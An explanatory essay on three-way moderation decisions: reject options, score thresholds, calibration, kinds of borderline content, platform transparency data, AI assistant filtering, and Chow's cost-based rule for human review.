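# Reject options, selective classification and human review for borderline content

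## Three-way decisions and borderline cases

Content moderation means deciding which posts, messages and requests an online service accepts. Social platforms moderate what their users publish, and companies that run AI assistants moderate both users' requests and the assistant's answers. There is far more content than people could read, so software makes most of the decisions. The simplest systems have two answers, allow and block. Many systems add a third option, which may be to send the item to a human reviewer, leave it up but show it to fewer people (called demotion), or give no answer.

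People who build and study these systems disagree about what the items in that third group have in common. Understanding the disagreement requires a few concepts from machine learning and one from the philosophy of language.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier is a program that sorts items into a fixed set of classes. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, describes how engineers usually make one. They collect examples that people have already labelled, in this case as "violates the rule" or "does not", and a training procedure searches for the mathematical function that gets the fewest labels wrong. The function can then label items that nobody has looked at. Schuster's example is a classifier for tumours, which are malignant or benign regardless of how people labelled them. A label on a post, however, records somebody's judgement about whether a rule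 applies, and other people may disagree.

Most moderation classifiers produce a score from 0 to 1 for how likely an item is to break a rule. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that returns a score for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. In an example from its documentation, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. Many websites would allow that frame, so OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

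The operator turns a score into an action by picking a threshold, the score at which the action changes. With a single threshold of 0.5, the system blocks every post that scores 0.5 or higher and allows the rest. It will make two kinds of error, wrongful blocks of harmless posts and missed violations. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful blocks but increases missed violations, and lowering it does the reverse. No single threshold can avoid both errors if some harmless posts get the same scores as some violating posts.

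Adding a second threshold creates a middle band, where the system neither allows nor blocks an item automatically. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) formally describes this arrangement. The system decides "no violation" by itself below the lower threshold and "violation" by itself at or above the upper one, and it sends everything in between to a person. An invented example with 10,000 posts illustrates the effect the middle band can have.

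| Score | Posts | Posts that break the rule | One threshold, at 0.5 | Two thresholds, at 0.2 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 | Allow: 90 missed violations | Allow: 90 missed violations |
| 0.30 | 600 | 180 | Allow: 180 missed violations | Human review |
| 0.60 | 300 | 180 | Block: 120 wrongful blocks | Human review |
| 0.95 | 100 | 95 | Block: 5 wrongful blocks | Block: 5 wrongful blocks |

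The single threshold produces 395 errors. The pair produces 95 and sends 900 posts to human reviewers. These figures assume, as Muric and Minton also do, that the reviewers are always right and that the scores mean what they appear to mean. The result also depends on how the scores are distributed. Muric and Minton work on matching records that refer to the same person or thing, where most scores are near 0 or 1 and few fall in between. With the same two thresholds, a classifier that scores half its items between 0.2 and 0.9 would overwhelm any review team.

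Machine-learning researchers call a classifier's option to give no label a reject option, or abstention, which is different from a moderator rejecting a post. Schuster distinguishes two ways of building it. In the first, an ordinary classifier makes a prediction and a separate step compares the certainty of that prediction with a threshold. A middle band between two thresholds is a reject option of this type. In the second, abstention is one more output that the classifier learns during training, sometimes from examples that people have labelled "abstain". This is closer to treating borderline items as a separate class.

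### Calibration

The figures in the table depend on about 95% of the posts scored 0.95 breaking the rule. Scores are calibrated when this kind of match holds along the whole scale, so that human labellers mark about 70% of items scored 0.7 as violating, and so on. If only half the posts scored 0.95 were violations, automatic blocking would remove 50 harmless posts in every 100 instead of 5, and the operator couldn't tell from the scores.

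This kind of overconfidence is common. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) audited a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each rated as toxic or not by several people. When the model's score was 0.97, on average only 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. Engineers can correct some of this after training. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a single number fitted on data kept out of training (*Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, 2026). Yadav used a more flexible correction and cut the average gap between score and human judgement on ordinary traffic from 0.33 to 0.13, which is still large for anyone choosing a threshold.

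Average calibration can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration gap of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on the harmless items that it wrongly flagged. An operator who looked only at the harmful items would have concluded that the model was well calibrated. Calibration can also change when a model is updated. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, so policies that rely on particular scores may need recalibrating.

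A harder problem is deciding what to calibrate against when raters disagree. Suppose half the raters call a comment toxic and half do not. Yadav treats the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic, but adds that 0.5 then represents a split over values, not an even chance of being objectively wrong. Baan and colleagues, whose work *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* discusses, go further and argue that the usual measure of calibration error is unsound when humans disagree. A rain forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but some posts have no later outcome that would show whether they were toxic.

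### Two meanings of "borderline"

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the example of "tall". A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him to the millimetre does not help. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses nearly the same example and adds that borderline cases show up in people's competing verdicts and ambivalent judgements.

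A case is borderline in this strict sense only if no method of inquiry would settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases absolute and distinguishes them from relative borderline cases, which a better method would settle. For example, a boy who looks borderline obese is a relative case if calculating his body mass index settles the question, and an absolute case only if every possible test would leave it open. Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. "Child" can mean somebody's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can resolve that ambiguity by saying which one was meant. Specifying "young person" would still not settle whether a particular teenager is a child.

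Platforms use "borderline" in a different sense, for content that comes close to breaking their rules without doing so. YouTube used the word this way in 2019, when it announced that it would recommend borderline content less often. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* describes content that does not violate policy "but may get close", such as a sexually suggestive pose or a gory image. Being close to a limit does not make a case vague. If a fairground ride requires a height of 1.40 metres, a child of 1.39 metres is very near the limit but clearly under it.

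In practice, the term "borderline content" often mixes the two senses. *Borderline Content* (Saltman and Hunt, 2023), written for an industry forum against terrorist use of the internet, defines the term as companies use it: content that comes close to violating a policy without clearly violating it. That definition covers both the child of 1.39 metres and the man of 1.8 metres. The paper also records a separate usage among researchers, who apply the term to legal speech that is unfit for a public forum, or "lawful but awful". The border also differs between services, since a professional networking site may remove violent images that a platform used by activists and journalists would keep.

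Adding a middle category does not get rid of sharp lines. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if we put a buffer zone between true and false, the line we hoped to avoid reappears at the edge of the buffer. Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, deny that borderline cases have borderline cases of their own. In moderation with thresholds at 0.2 and 0.9, a post scored 0.199 is published without review, while one scored 0.201 waits for a reviewer.

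### Three sources of doubt

Take a platform with the rule "no threats of violence", and suppose that its classifier gives each of three posts a score of 0.6.

The first post reads "I could murder a curry". In British speech this means the writer is hungry, and nobody who knows the phrase would see a threat in it. The classifier was trained on data with little British dialect and responds to the word "murder". This is classifier uncertainty, which a better model or more training data would remove. Schuster describes a similar failure in a dog breed classifier that was trained only on summer photographs and is then given a photograph of a dog in the snow. Moderation systems also make this kind of error. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, a study from 2026, compares how the same content is treated in plain English and in a mixture of languages. When the two versions lead to different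 actions, the system in the study sends the case to human review. This is sensible because the content has not changed, so the software must be at fault.

The second post is "See you after school tomorrow." It may come from a friend who wants to play football or from a boy who has been beating the recipient up all term, and even a perfect reader of English could not tell which from these five words. This is request ambiguity, which means doubt about what an item means or what its author intends. The term covers posts as well as requests to an AI assistant. More context would remove the doubt, and the previous ten messages between the two pupils would probably be enough.

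The third is "Someone should slap that minister". Suppose the moderator knows all the facts, including that the author is a retired teacher who was annoyed about a tax, has never hit anyone, and wrote for forty followers who took the post as grumbling. It is still unclear whether the post is a threat of violence. It calls for a violent act against a real person, but it is also a common way to complain about politicians. More facts about the teacher would not settle the question, because the uncertainty is about what the word "threat" covers. This is policy vagueness, where it remains unclear whether a rule applies even when all the facts of the case are known.

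A real case comes close to the third post. In January 2024 a user of Threads, Meta's text platform, replied to a post about Japan's prime minister with hashtags telling him to "drop dead". Two moderators in turn judged that the reply broke the rule on violence and incitement. Both spoke Japanese and understood the local politics, so a lack of context does not explain much. Meta restored the reply only after the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's moderation decisions, took up the case. In *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister*, the Board found the phrase figurative and complained that Meta's policy still does not clearly separate literal from figurative threats. The policy counts any "call for violence against a target" as a threat, although Meta accepts in its stated rationale that people often call for violence casually. The Board did reach a verdict, though,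 so the problem may be a badly drafted policy more than a question without an answer.

Careful drafting can remove many borderline cases. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model that labels content according to a written policy, contrasts a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a ban on calls for violence, where the policy defines violence and lists the groups. A platform can decide what the terms in its rules mean, whereas an ordinary speaker cannot make "tall" mean "over 1.8 metres" just by deciding so. It could ban every call to strike a named person, even as a joke, and the slap post would then clearly violate the policy. But the platform would also remove many posts that are only grumbling. A less strict rule may only shift the vagueness to another term. Since April 2024 Meta has required threats of serious injury against public figures to be "credible"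 before it removes them, so moderators must now decide what is credible.

Other researchers classify borderline cases differently. Schuster reports that machine-learning writers use "ambiguity" whenever an input seems to belong to two classes at once, which would group the school post with the slap post although only one of them needs more context. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) attribute disagreement among people who label data for AI safety to mistakes in carrying out the task, unclear policy wording, and differences in values. They admit that the last two are hard to separate, since clarifying a policy often means choosing whose values count. The same difficulty arises with the slap post, where two moderators may disagree because the rule is unclear or because one of them thinks ministers should put up with more abuse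 than other people.

The score of 0.6 does not show which kind of doubt produced it. Disagreement among human raters is a better clue in some cases, but *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses it only as a stand-in for how urgently an item needs review, and warns that it does not directly identify a clash of values or an ambiguous item. Telling the sources of doubt apart requires tests designed for that purpose.

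### The question and five answers

An operator who believes the middle band is full of curry posts will want a better model, while one who believes it is full of slap posts will want a better rule or will accept that some posts have no right answer. There are five competing views of what the band contains and why it begins and ends where it does. They are not strictly exclusive, since a company could hold one view about where its band ought to lie and another about where it has ended up.

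1. The band is a matter of cost, and covers the scores at which a human check is cheaper than the errors that an automatic decision would risk.
2. The operator promises a maximum error rate, and the band holds whatever the classifier must leave undecided to keep that promise.
3. Reviewers can handle only so many items a day, and the band is as wide as their working hours allow.
4. Borderline content is a real category with features of its own, and it would still be there if the classifier were perfect.
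5. Much of the middle tier is over-enforcement against acceptable speech, and platforms should shrink it.

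## How platforms and AI assistants sort content into tiers

### One post on Facebook

Suppose the retired teacher posts "Someone should slap that minister" on Facebook. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of what happens next. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to publish figures on their moderation twice a year. This report covers January to June 2025.

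Software checks the post first. Rate limits stop accounts that post faster than a person could, and matching tools look for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. Neither would affect the teacher. Classifiers then estimate how likely the post is to violate a particular policy. Depending on the result, the system leaves the post alone, demotes it, removes it or selects it for human review.

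Meta ranks items in its review queue by severity, by how widely they are spreading and by the likelihood of a violation, rather than by order of arrival. A mild complaint with forty readers would rank low on severity and spread. Readers can also report a post for review. If they report it as illegal, and not only as a breach of Facebook's rules, Meta's staff assess the report by hand unless it duplicates an earlier one. The median time to act on these reports was 9.2 hours.

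Reviewers often specialise in a policy area or a region. When they find a violation, they mark which rule the post broke, and Meta trains its classifiers on those marks. If reviewers regularly remove jokes about slapping ministers, the classifiers will give similar jokes higher scores.

Meta gives little detail about second opinions, except that complex decisions may need guidance from specialised staff, which takes longer. Appeals are better documented. If a reviewer removes the post, the teacher can ask for another review, and so can a reader whose report Meta turned down. The median decision time for these complaints was 0.9 hours, and some cases can go on to the Oversight Board. Across the industry, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have contested under the Act, according to the European Commission.

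Meta documents the order of these steps, but not the thresholds that separate them. Its tables of moderation measures also include only items it acted against, so they omit posts that reviewers read and left up. Outsiders have to infer how wide the middle band is and how reviewers decide most of the cases in it.

### How much is automatic

Facebook's removals in the EU in the first half of 2025 show how much automation varies from rule to rule.

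| Rule | Items removed | Share removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1,612,707 | 71% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |
| All rules, including others | 23,800,120 | 81% |

Spam accounts for nearly half of the total, and without it the automated share falls to 66%. The teacher's post would come under violence and incitement, where automation accounted for only one removal in nine. This may be because possible threats mostly score in the middle band, or because the classifier gives many real threats low scores, so that reviewers find them only when users complain.

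TikTok relies more heavily on software. According to the trade site Social Media Today, it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. For the previous six months, the site reported, TikTok put that share at 93.8% and said that 97.6% of its automated decisions had proved correct. That accuracy figure covers wrongful blocks but does not measure how many violations the software missed.

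Platforms' own figures can conflict. Besides publishing transparency reports, platforms must send a public EU database a statement of reasons for each restriction they impose. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two sources for eight platforms in the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements. TikTok's figures were fairly consistent on automation, and it marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X usually acted on the day the content appeared. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on user content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contains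 only 170,000 such actions.

The accuracy figures in these reports can also be misleading. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had an accuracy of 100% after rounding but a recall of 52%, meaning that it caught about half of the violations. Both figures can be true because almost all posts are harmless, so a classifier that misses half the violations still gets nearly every post right. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

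The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) notes that Meta and other companies are moving towards enforcing their rules with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. In October 2026 the Board was still asking for public comments on how such systems should route content and when they should escalate it to people.

### Inferring human review from delays

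Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, publishes its moderation labels and the time it applied each one, so outsiders can check some of this. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected the labels from 2025, recovered the posts behind about 10.7 million of them, and measured the delay between posting and labelling. They assumed that software applied the labels that arrived in large numbers within seconds, and that people played a substantial part in those that took hours or days.

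Bluesky's labelling delays fell into two groups, one measured in seconds and the other in days. The median was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 4.9 seconds for "graphic media", but 8.4 days for "rude", 10.8 days for "threat" and 13 days for "intolerant". Some labels seem to combine automated and manual labelling. Half of the self-harm labels arrived within about ten seconds, while the slowest 5% took more than ten days. Bluesky's transparency report supports this reading, since it lists "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" as manual labels and puts the manual share at 8% for self-harm and 18% for nudity.

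Delay is still a rough measure of human involvement. It includes the days before anyone reported a post, so a median of 10.8 days for threats does not mean that moderators spent that long considering them. Half of all takedowns came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after posting, a regularity that a scheduled batch job could also produce. The label for erotic art had a median delay of 10.8 days, although Bluesky reported no manual use of it in 2025. Singh and colleagues found an explanation in the previous year's report: Bluesky mostly applied this label after users appealed the software's misclassification of their drawings.

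The team also judged 1,000 labelled posts themselves and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. Agreement was 90% for the automated labels and 76% for the manual ones, with "rude" lowest at 51%. Nearly all the "rude" posts were replies, and the researchers read them without the surrounding conversations, which the moderators may have seen. This in effect added request ambiguity to the test, so the results do not show that Bluesky's moderators are worse than its software.

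A random sample of another 1,000 posts contained 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six. With so few cases, the true share of harmful posts that Bluesky labels could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 41%. Seventeen of the 27 belonged under labels that people apply, and Bluesky had labelled none of those. Moderators usually see only posts that users report or software flags.

Bluesky's image rules, as published in 2024, have no middle band of scores that sends an image to human review. A commercial classifier scores each image for many visual concepts, and fixed rules turn the scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 triggers a label, but 0.95 does not. Singh and colleagues searched unlabelled images that resembled labelled ones and found 36 missed violations. In 22 of them, at least one relevant score lay between 0.55 and the labelling threshold. A second threshold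 at 0.55 would have sent those 22 to a reviewer, along with an unknown number of harmless images. Bluesky may have changed its rules since 2024, though the published version reproduced 93% of its labels in a check on 336 posts.

### A request to an AI assistant

An AI assistant has more options than a platform because it writes the content itself. For example, a parent might ask "Which cleaning products give off a dangerous gas when mixed?" to keep a child safe, while someone else might ask because they want to make the gas. The assistant can ask what the information is for, although a person with bad intentions can lie. It can answer in full and add a warning, or name the products to keep apart but leave out quantities and methods. The company that runs the assistant can also have its staff review the conversation.

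In 2025, Yuan and colleagues described "safe completion", OpenAI's method for training models to give partial answers. The model answers the harmless part of a request and withholds the dangerous detail, where earlier training would have led it to refuse outright. The training focuses more on whether the answer is safe than on the request. If an answer is safe to give to both a parent and a poisoner, the model does not need to determine which of them is asking.

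Companies can also add this step from outside the model. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared blocking with rewriting. In the rewriting setup, a filter checks the assistant's finished answer. If the filter flags the answer, a second model rewrites it once, and the system blocks it only if the filter flags the new version too.

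They used 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Trained annotators had written the prompts for this purpose, and people then judged the results. In the table, an answer is useful if it reached the user and was harmless and relevant. Both columns show shares of all prompts.

| Setup | Useful answers | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.68% |
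| Block flagged requests | 47.84% | 1.28% |
| Block flagged answers | 85.68% | 2.40% |
| Block flagged requests and answers | 45.84% | 0.96% |
| Rewrite flagged answers | 95.04% | 2.40% |

The models already handled most harmful requests safely, so the filter's blocks stopped many conversations that would have ended well. Replacing blocks with rewrites cut the number of blocked prompts from 120 to 3. The same 30 harmful answers reached users in both setups, because the filter had never flagged them.

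The gain in usefulness is smaller than it looks, because the scoring rules count a refusal as relevant if it refers to the user's request and includes an explanation. When Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 rewritten outputs, 72 were refusals of this kind and only 37 gave a substantive answer. A considerate refusal is better than a standard error message, but the user still does not get what they asked for. Some rewrites of answers related to self-harm also left out information about crisis services, which may be the most important part.

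The prompts were also much more dangerous than ordinary traffic. On ToxicChat, a public collection of prompts from real chatbot conversations, rewriting raised the share of useful answers from 92.55% to 95.99%, while harmful answers stayed at 0.62%. That test used a different filter and AI graders, so it is better evidence that rewriting helps than of how much it helps.

### Why a live conversation leaves less time

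None of these setups includes a human reviewer. A post can gain readers for weeks, so removing it after nine hours, or even ten days, still prevents some of the harm. But an assistant's answer usually has one reader, who expects it within seconds and may act on it immediately.

Automated checks can also be too slow, because assistants usually display an answer while they are still producing it. A filter that needs the complete answer must either hold the text back or withdraw words that the user may already have read. Rewriting adds to the wait. In the Microsoft and Goodfire tests, it took 13.8 seconds on average when a language model first classified the user's intent and the subject, and 0.47 seconds when small, specialised classifiers did this. If the assistant can also send emails or run programs, a check on its final answer may come too late to prevent harm, so such systems need checks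 on the request or before each action.

Staff tend to review conversations with AI assistants afterwards, and their decisions concern the account more than any single answer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that when the company's software flags activity, reviewers may find a violation or a sign that the user could commit violence, pass the case on for more detailed human review, or dismiss it as low risk. Users can appeal a ban.

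### The Tumbler Ridge account

One such escalation became public after a mass shooting. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

The main source for what happened inside OpenAI is a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy. O'Leary (2026) writes that an automated system detected the account and that OpenAI then sent it to human review. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the standard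 for a referral at the time.

The sequence of events is well sourced. A senior OpenAI executive described it in writing to a government, and CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports the company's confirmation that staff had considered a referral. But the press reports, like the executive's account, rely on OpenAI for what its reviewers decided. In the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), the police confirm only that the company contacted them after the shooting.

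Without the conversations, it is much harder to judge whether the reviewers applied their standard correctly. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

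The reviewers used two thresholds, a lower one for banning an account and a higher one for calling the police, and this account fell between them. They had determined that the user broke the rules, but they did not know what she would do next, and a clearer usage policy or a more accurate reading of her messages might not have helped them predict it. The ban also did not keep her off the service. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

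OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring users to law enforcement, so its reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary writes that the company would report the same account today. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The post gives no breakdown, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of those users posed a real danger. The company also plans to make ChatGPT more cautious with information that could be misused if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, so the same question could get a fuller or more guarded answer depending on what the user wrote before.

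## First view: the band is set by the costs of error and review

On this view, the middle band holds the items for which a human check costs less than the mistakes it would prevent. The idea comes from work in the 1950s on machines that read printed text. Worn type or electrical noise could make a 3 hard to distinguish from an 8, so designers had to decide when the machine should choose the likelier character and when it should pass the character to a person. C. K. Chow, who worked at the computer maker Burroughs, gave a general rule for making that decision.

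### Chow's rule

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treats reading as a decision under uncertainty. The designer first assigns a cost to each possible outcome. The machine then calculates how probable the scanned signal would be for each character and picks the answer with the lowest expected cost, which is the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability. The design has one channel for each character and another for rejection, so rejection is one of the answers the machine can pick.

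Suppose a machine reads a smudged character as an 8, with a 70% chance of being right. If a misread character costs a dollar and a clerk can check one for 10 cents, guessing costs 30 cents on average, so the machine should leave the character to the clerk. If the print were cleaner and the chance of being right were 95%, guessing would cost only 5 cents on average, and the machine should guess.

Under Chow's rule, a system abstains when the expected cost of its best label is higher than the cost of abstaining. If all mistakes cost the same, the designer needs only one threshold, set on the probability of the best label. In the example the threshold is 0.9, because below it the expected cost of a mistake is more than 10 cents. Chow also considered designers who have no cost figures and instead fix the share of characters to reject. Other designers fix an error rate, which leads to the second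 view.

### What each extra review buys

Fewer errors mean more reviews, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derives a general relation between the two. It follows quickly from formulas in Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. Let t be the threshold on certainty, R the share of items that go to review, and E the share that the system labels by itself and gets wrong. If the operator raises t slightly, the items that newly go to review all have a certainty of about t, and the system would have mislabelled a share 1 − t of them. So E falls as R grows, at the rate

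dE/dR = −(1 − t).

The 10,000 invented posts from the first section show how fast the returns diminish. The system would allow posts scored 0.30 and be right 70% of the time, so their certainty is 0.70.

| Certainty | Posts | Errors without review | Errors prevented per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 300 | 120 | 40 |
| 0.70 | 600 | 180 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9,000 | 90 | 1 |

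If an error costs ten times as much as a review, reviews are worthwhile as long as 100 of them prevent more than ten errors. The operator should review only the 900 least certain posts. Muric and Minton make the same point with scores. They value the review of an item scored p at p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so the value is highest when p is 0.5.

The relation also lets an operator estimate its error rate without any true labels, by counting how many items fall at each level of certainty. In the table, the expected errors add up to 395. Hellman and Raviv also show that the size of the band, R, cannot exceed the classifier's error rate without review, divided by 1 − t. A classifier that would mislabel 2% of items therefore sends at most 20% of them to reviewers at a threshold of 0.9. If a platform with that classifier and threshold found half its posts in the band, its scores could not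 be true probabilities.

### Two errors with different prices

Misreading a 3 as an 8 may be about as bad as misreading an 8 as a 3, but leaving up a death threat is a very different mistake from deleting a joke. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, M the cost of a missed violation, B the cost of a wrongful block, and r the cost of a review.

- Allowing the post has an expected cost of p × M.
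- Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B.
- Reviewing it costs r, whatever p is.

Review is cheaper than allowing when p is above r/M and cheaper than blocking when p is below 1 − r/B, so the middle band lies between those two values. With M = 10 and B = 4, the band changes with the cost of review as follows.

| Cost of a review | Allow below | Block above | A post scored 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
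| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.875 | Review |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.75 | Review |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Block |
| More than 2.86 | 0.286 | 0.286 | Block |

The band vanishes when r reaches MB/(M + B), about 2.86 here, because the two thresholds meet. For any larger r, the system has a single threshold at 0.286, where allowing and blocking have the same expected cost.

The joke about murdering a curry, the message about meeting after school and the post about slapping a minister all scored 0.6. When a review costs 1, a person reviews all three. When a review costs 2, the system blocks all three, although the posts, the rule and the classifier are the same. If the cost view is right, reading a post and the rule is not enough to tell whether the post belongs in the band.

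The costs affect the band in different ways. Suppose a scandal makes missed violations four times as costly, so that M rises from 10 to 40 while r stays at 2. The lower threshold drops from 0.20 to 0.05, but the upper one stays at 0.50 because it depends only on how blocking compares with review, and neither lets a violation through. A platform that minimises its costs would respond by reviewing more content, without automatically blocking more. If it starts blocking more, some other cost has probably changed too, such as the cost of review.

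Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, did a similar calculation with medical data. A neural network used the records of 768 women to diagnose diabetes, rule it out or call for another test. Tortorella kept the network and the cost of another test fixed and tried seven sets of costs for right and wrong diagnoses. With four of them, the best rule was never to abstain. With the other three, as the cost of errors rose, the band ran from 0.20 to 0.25, then from 0.10 to 0.70, and finally from 0.10 to 0.90. With the widest band, the network left 70% of the diabetic women and 57% of the healthy ones in the test set undecided. Only about 150 records were available for choosing the thresholds and testing them, so other patients might well have given different thresholds.

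This calculation explains human review better than it explains demotion. Suppose demotion halves a post's audience, the harm from a violation is proportional to the audience reached, and the loss from a wrongful restriction is proportional to the audience lost. The expected cost of demoting is then the average of the expected costs of allowing and blocking, so it can't be lower than both. For a post with p = 0.3, the expected cost is 3 for allowing, 2.8 for blocking and 2.9 for demoting. Demotion is the best choice only if the costs are not proportional to audience, for example because authors consider losing half their readers much less than half as bad as losing the post.

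For an AI assistant, r includes the user's wait as well as the reviewer's pay. The wait alone could easily make r so high that the band vanishes, which would fit with the fact that live conversations have no human reviewers.

### Where the prices come from

Numbers such as M = 10 are easier to invent than to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates them for a system in which a language model labels content and a second, smaller model predicts whether each label is correct. Labels that look doubtful go to a person. The paper calculates the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the revenue a business could expect to lose when undetected errors drive customers away. It sets the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error.

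At that cost, Chow's rule would send nothing to review. If M and B are equal, the band vanishes once a review costs more than half as much as an error, because any label that is more likely wrong than right can be reversed without review, which keeps the chance of error at or below half. Yet with GPT-4o-mini as the labelling model, the system escalated 16% of the items in a text test. One reason is that it could only accept a label or escalate it, not reverse it.

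The other reason is the cost formula, which adds the price of each error that gets through and subtracts the price of each error that reviewers catch. This counts the benefit of each caught error twice, which has the same effect on the threshold as cutting the relative price of a review from 0.64 to 0.32. The reported fall in costs, from $132 with the best simpler method to $38, therefore does not measure money saved. The new method did rank the likely errors better, and it escalated 148 items, compared with 331 for the simpler one.

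This measure also counts only the business's losses. It records no cost when a user receives threats or loses a harmless post but stays on the platform. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity of the content, the reviewer's expertise and the platform's tolerance for risk, but their model uses one fixed cost for every error.

*How do you feel?* (2023), a study of hate speech detection, bases confidence thresholds on the value that users attach to right and wrong decisions. Suppose wrongly labelling a post as hate speech is nine times as bad as a correct label is good. The system should apply the label only when it is at least 90% confident, because nine correct labels are needed to make up for one mistake. In general, if a mistake is γ times as bad as a correct decision is good, the threshold is γ/(γ + 1). Decisions that a post is harmless have their own γ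 and threshold. The formula leaves out reviewers' wages, so it gives the band that users would want if human review cost nothing. A platform that pays its reviewers will usually prefer a narrower band.

The choice of classifier also depends on how heavily an operator weighs each kind of error. In *Safety-Flag*, OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items but wrongly flagged only 10% of harmless ones. It had the lowest weighted error of the models compared when both kinds of error counted equally and at most 5% of the content was harmful. When a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, models with fewer misses had the advantage. Equal weights are hard to justify in that setting, because with 5% harmful content OLMo would make about 12 errors per 100 items, while a system that allowed everything would make five. Anyone who runs a moderation system must therefore think a miss is much worse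 than a false alarm.

### What counts as an error

The smudged character in Chow's example was originally a particular character, even if nobody can now tell which one. Likewise, M and B make sense only if each post either breaks the rule or does not. The curry joke and the school message meet this condition. But if it is unclear whether "threat" covers the post about slapping a minister, it is also unclear what p is the probability of and whether blocking the post would be an error.

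An operator can avoid this problem by treating the final reviewer's verdict as the true label, so that p becomes the probability that the reviewer will find a violation. The thresholds then work as before. But this makes the reviewer right by definition, so review removes every error in the calculation, even if two reviewers would reach opposite verdicts. If reviewers can be wrong, the expected cost of their mistakes should be included in r, which makes the band narrower.

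### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow proved that his rule gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections if the system has the exact probabilities. Real classifiers estimate them, and a wrong estimate can lead to a decision with a much higher expected cost. In Yadav's audit, for example, some comments scored 0.97 although only 49% of raters called them toxic. With B = 4 and r = 0.5, a system that treated the score as the true probability would calculate the expected cost of an automatic block as 0.03 × 4 = 0.12. If 49% is the true probability, the expected cost is 0.51 × 4 = 2.04, about four times the cost of a review.

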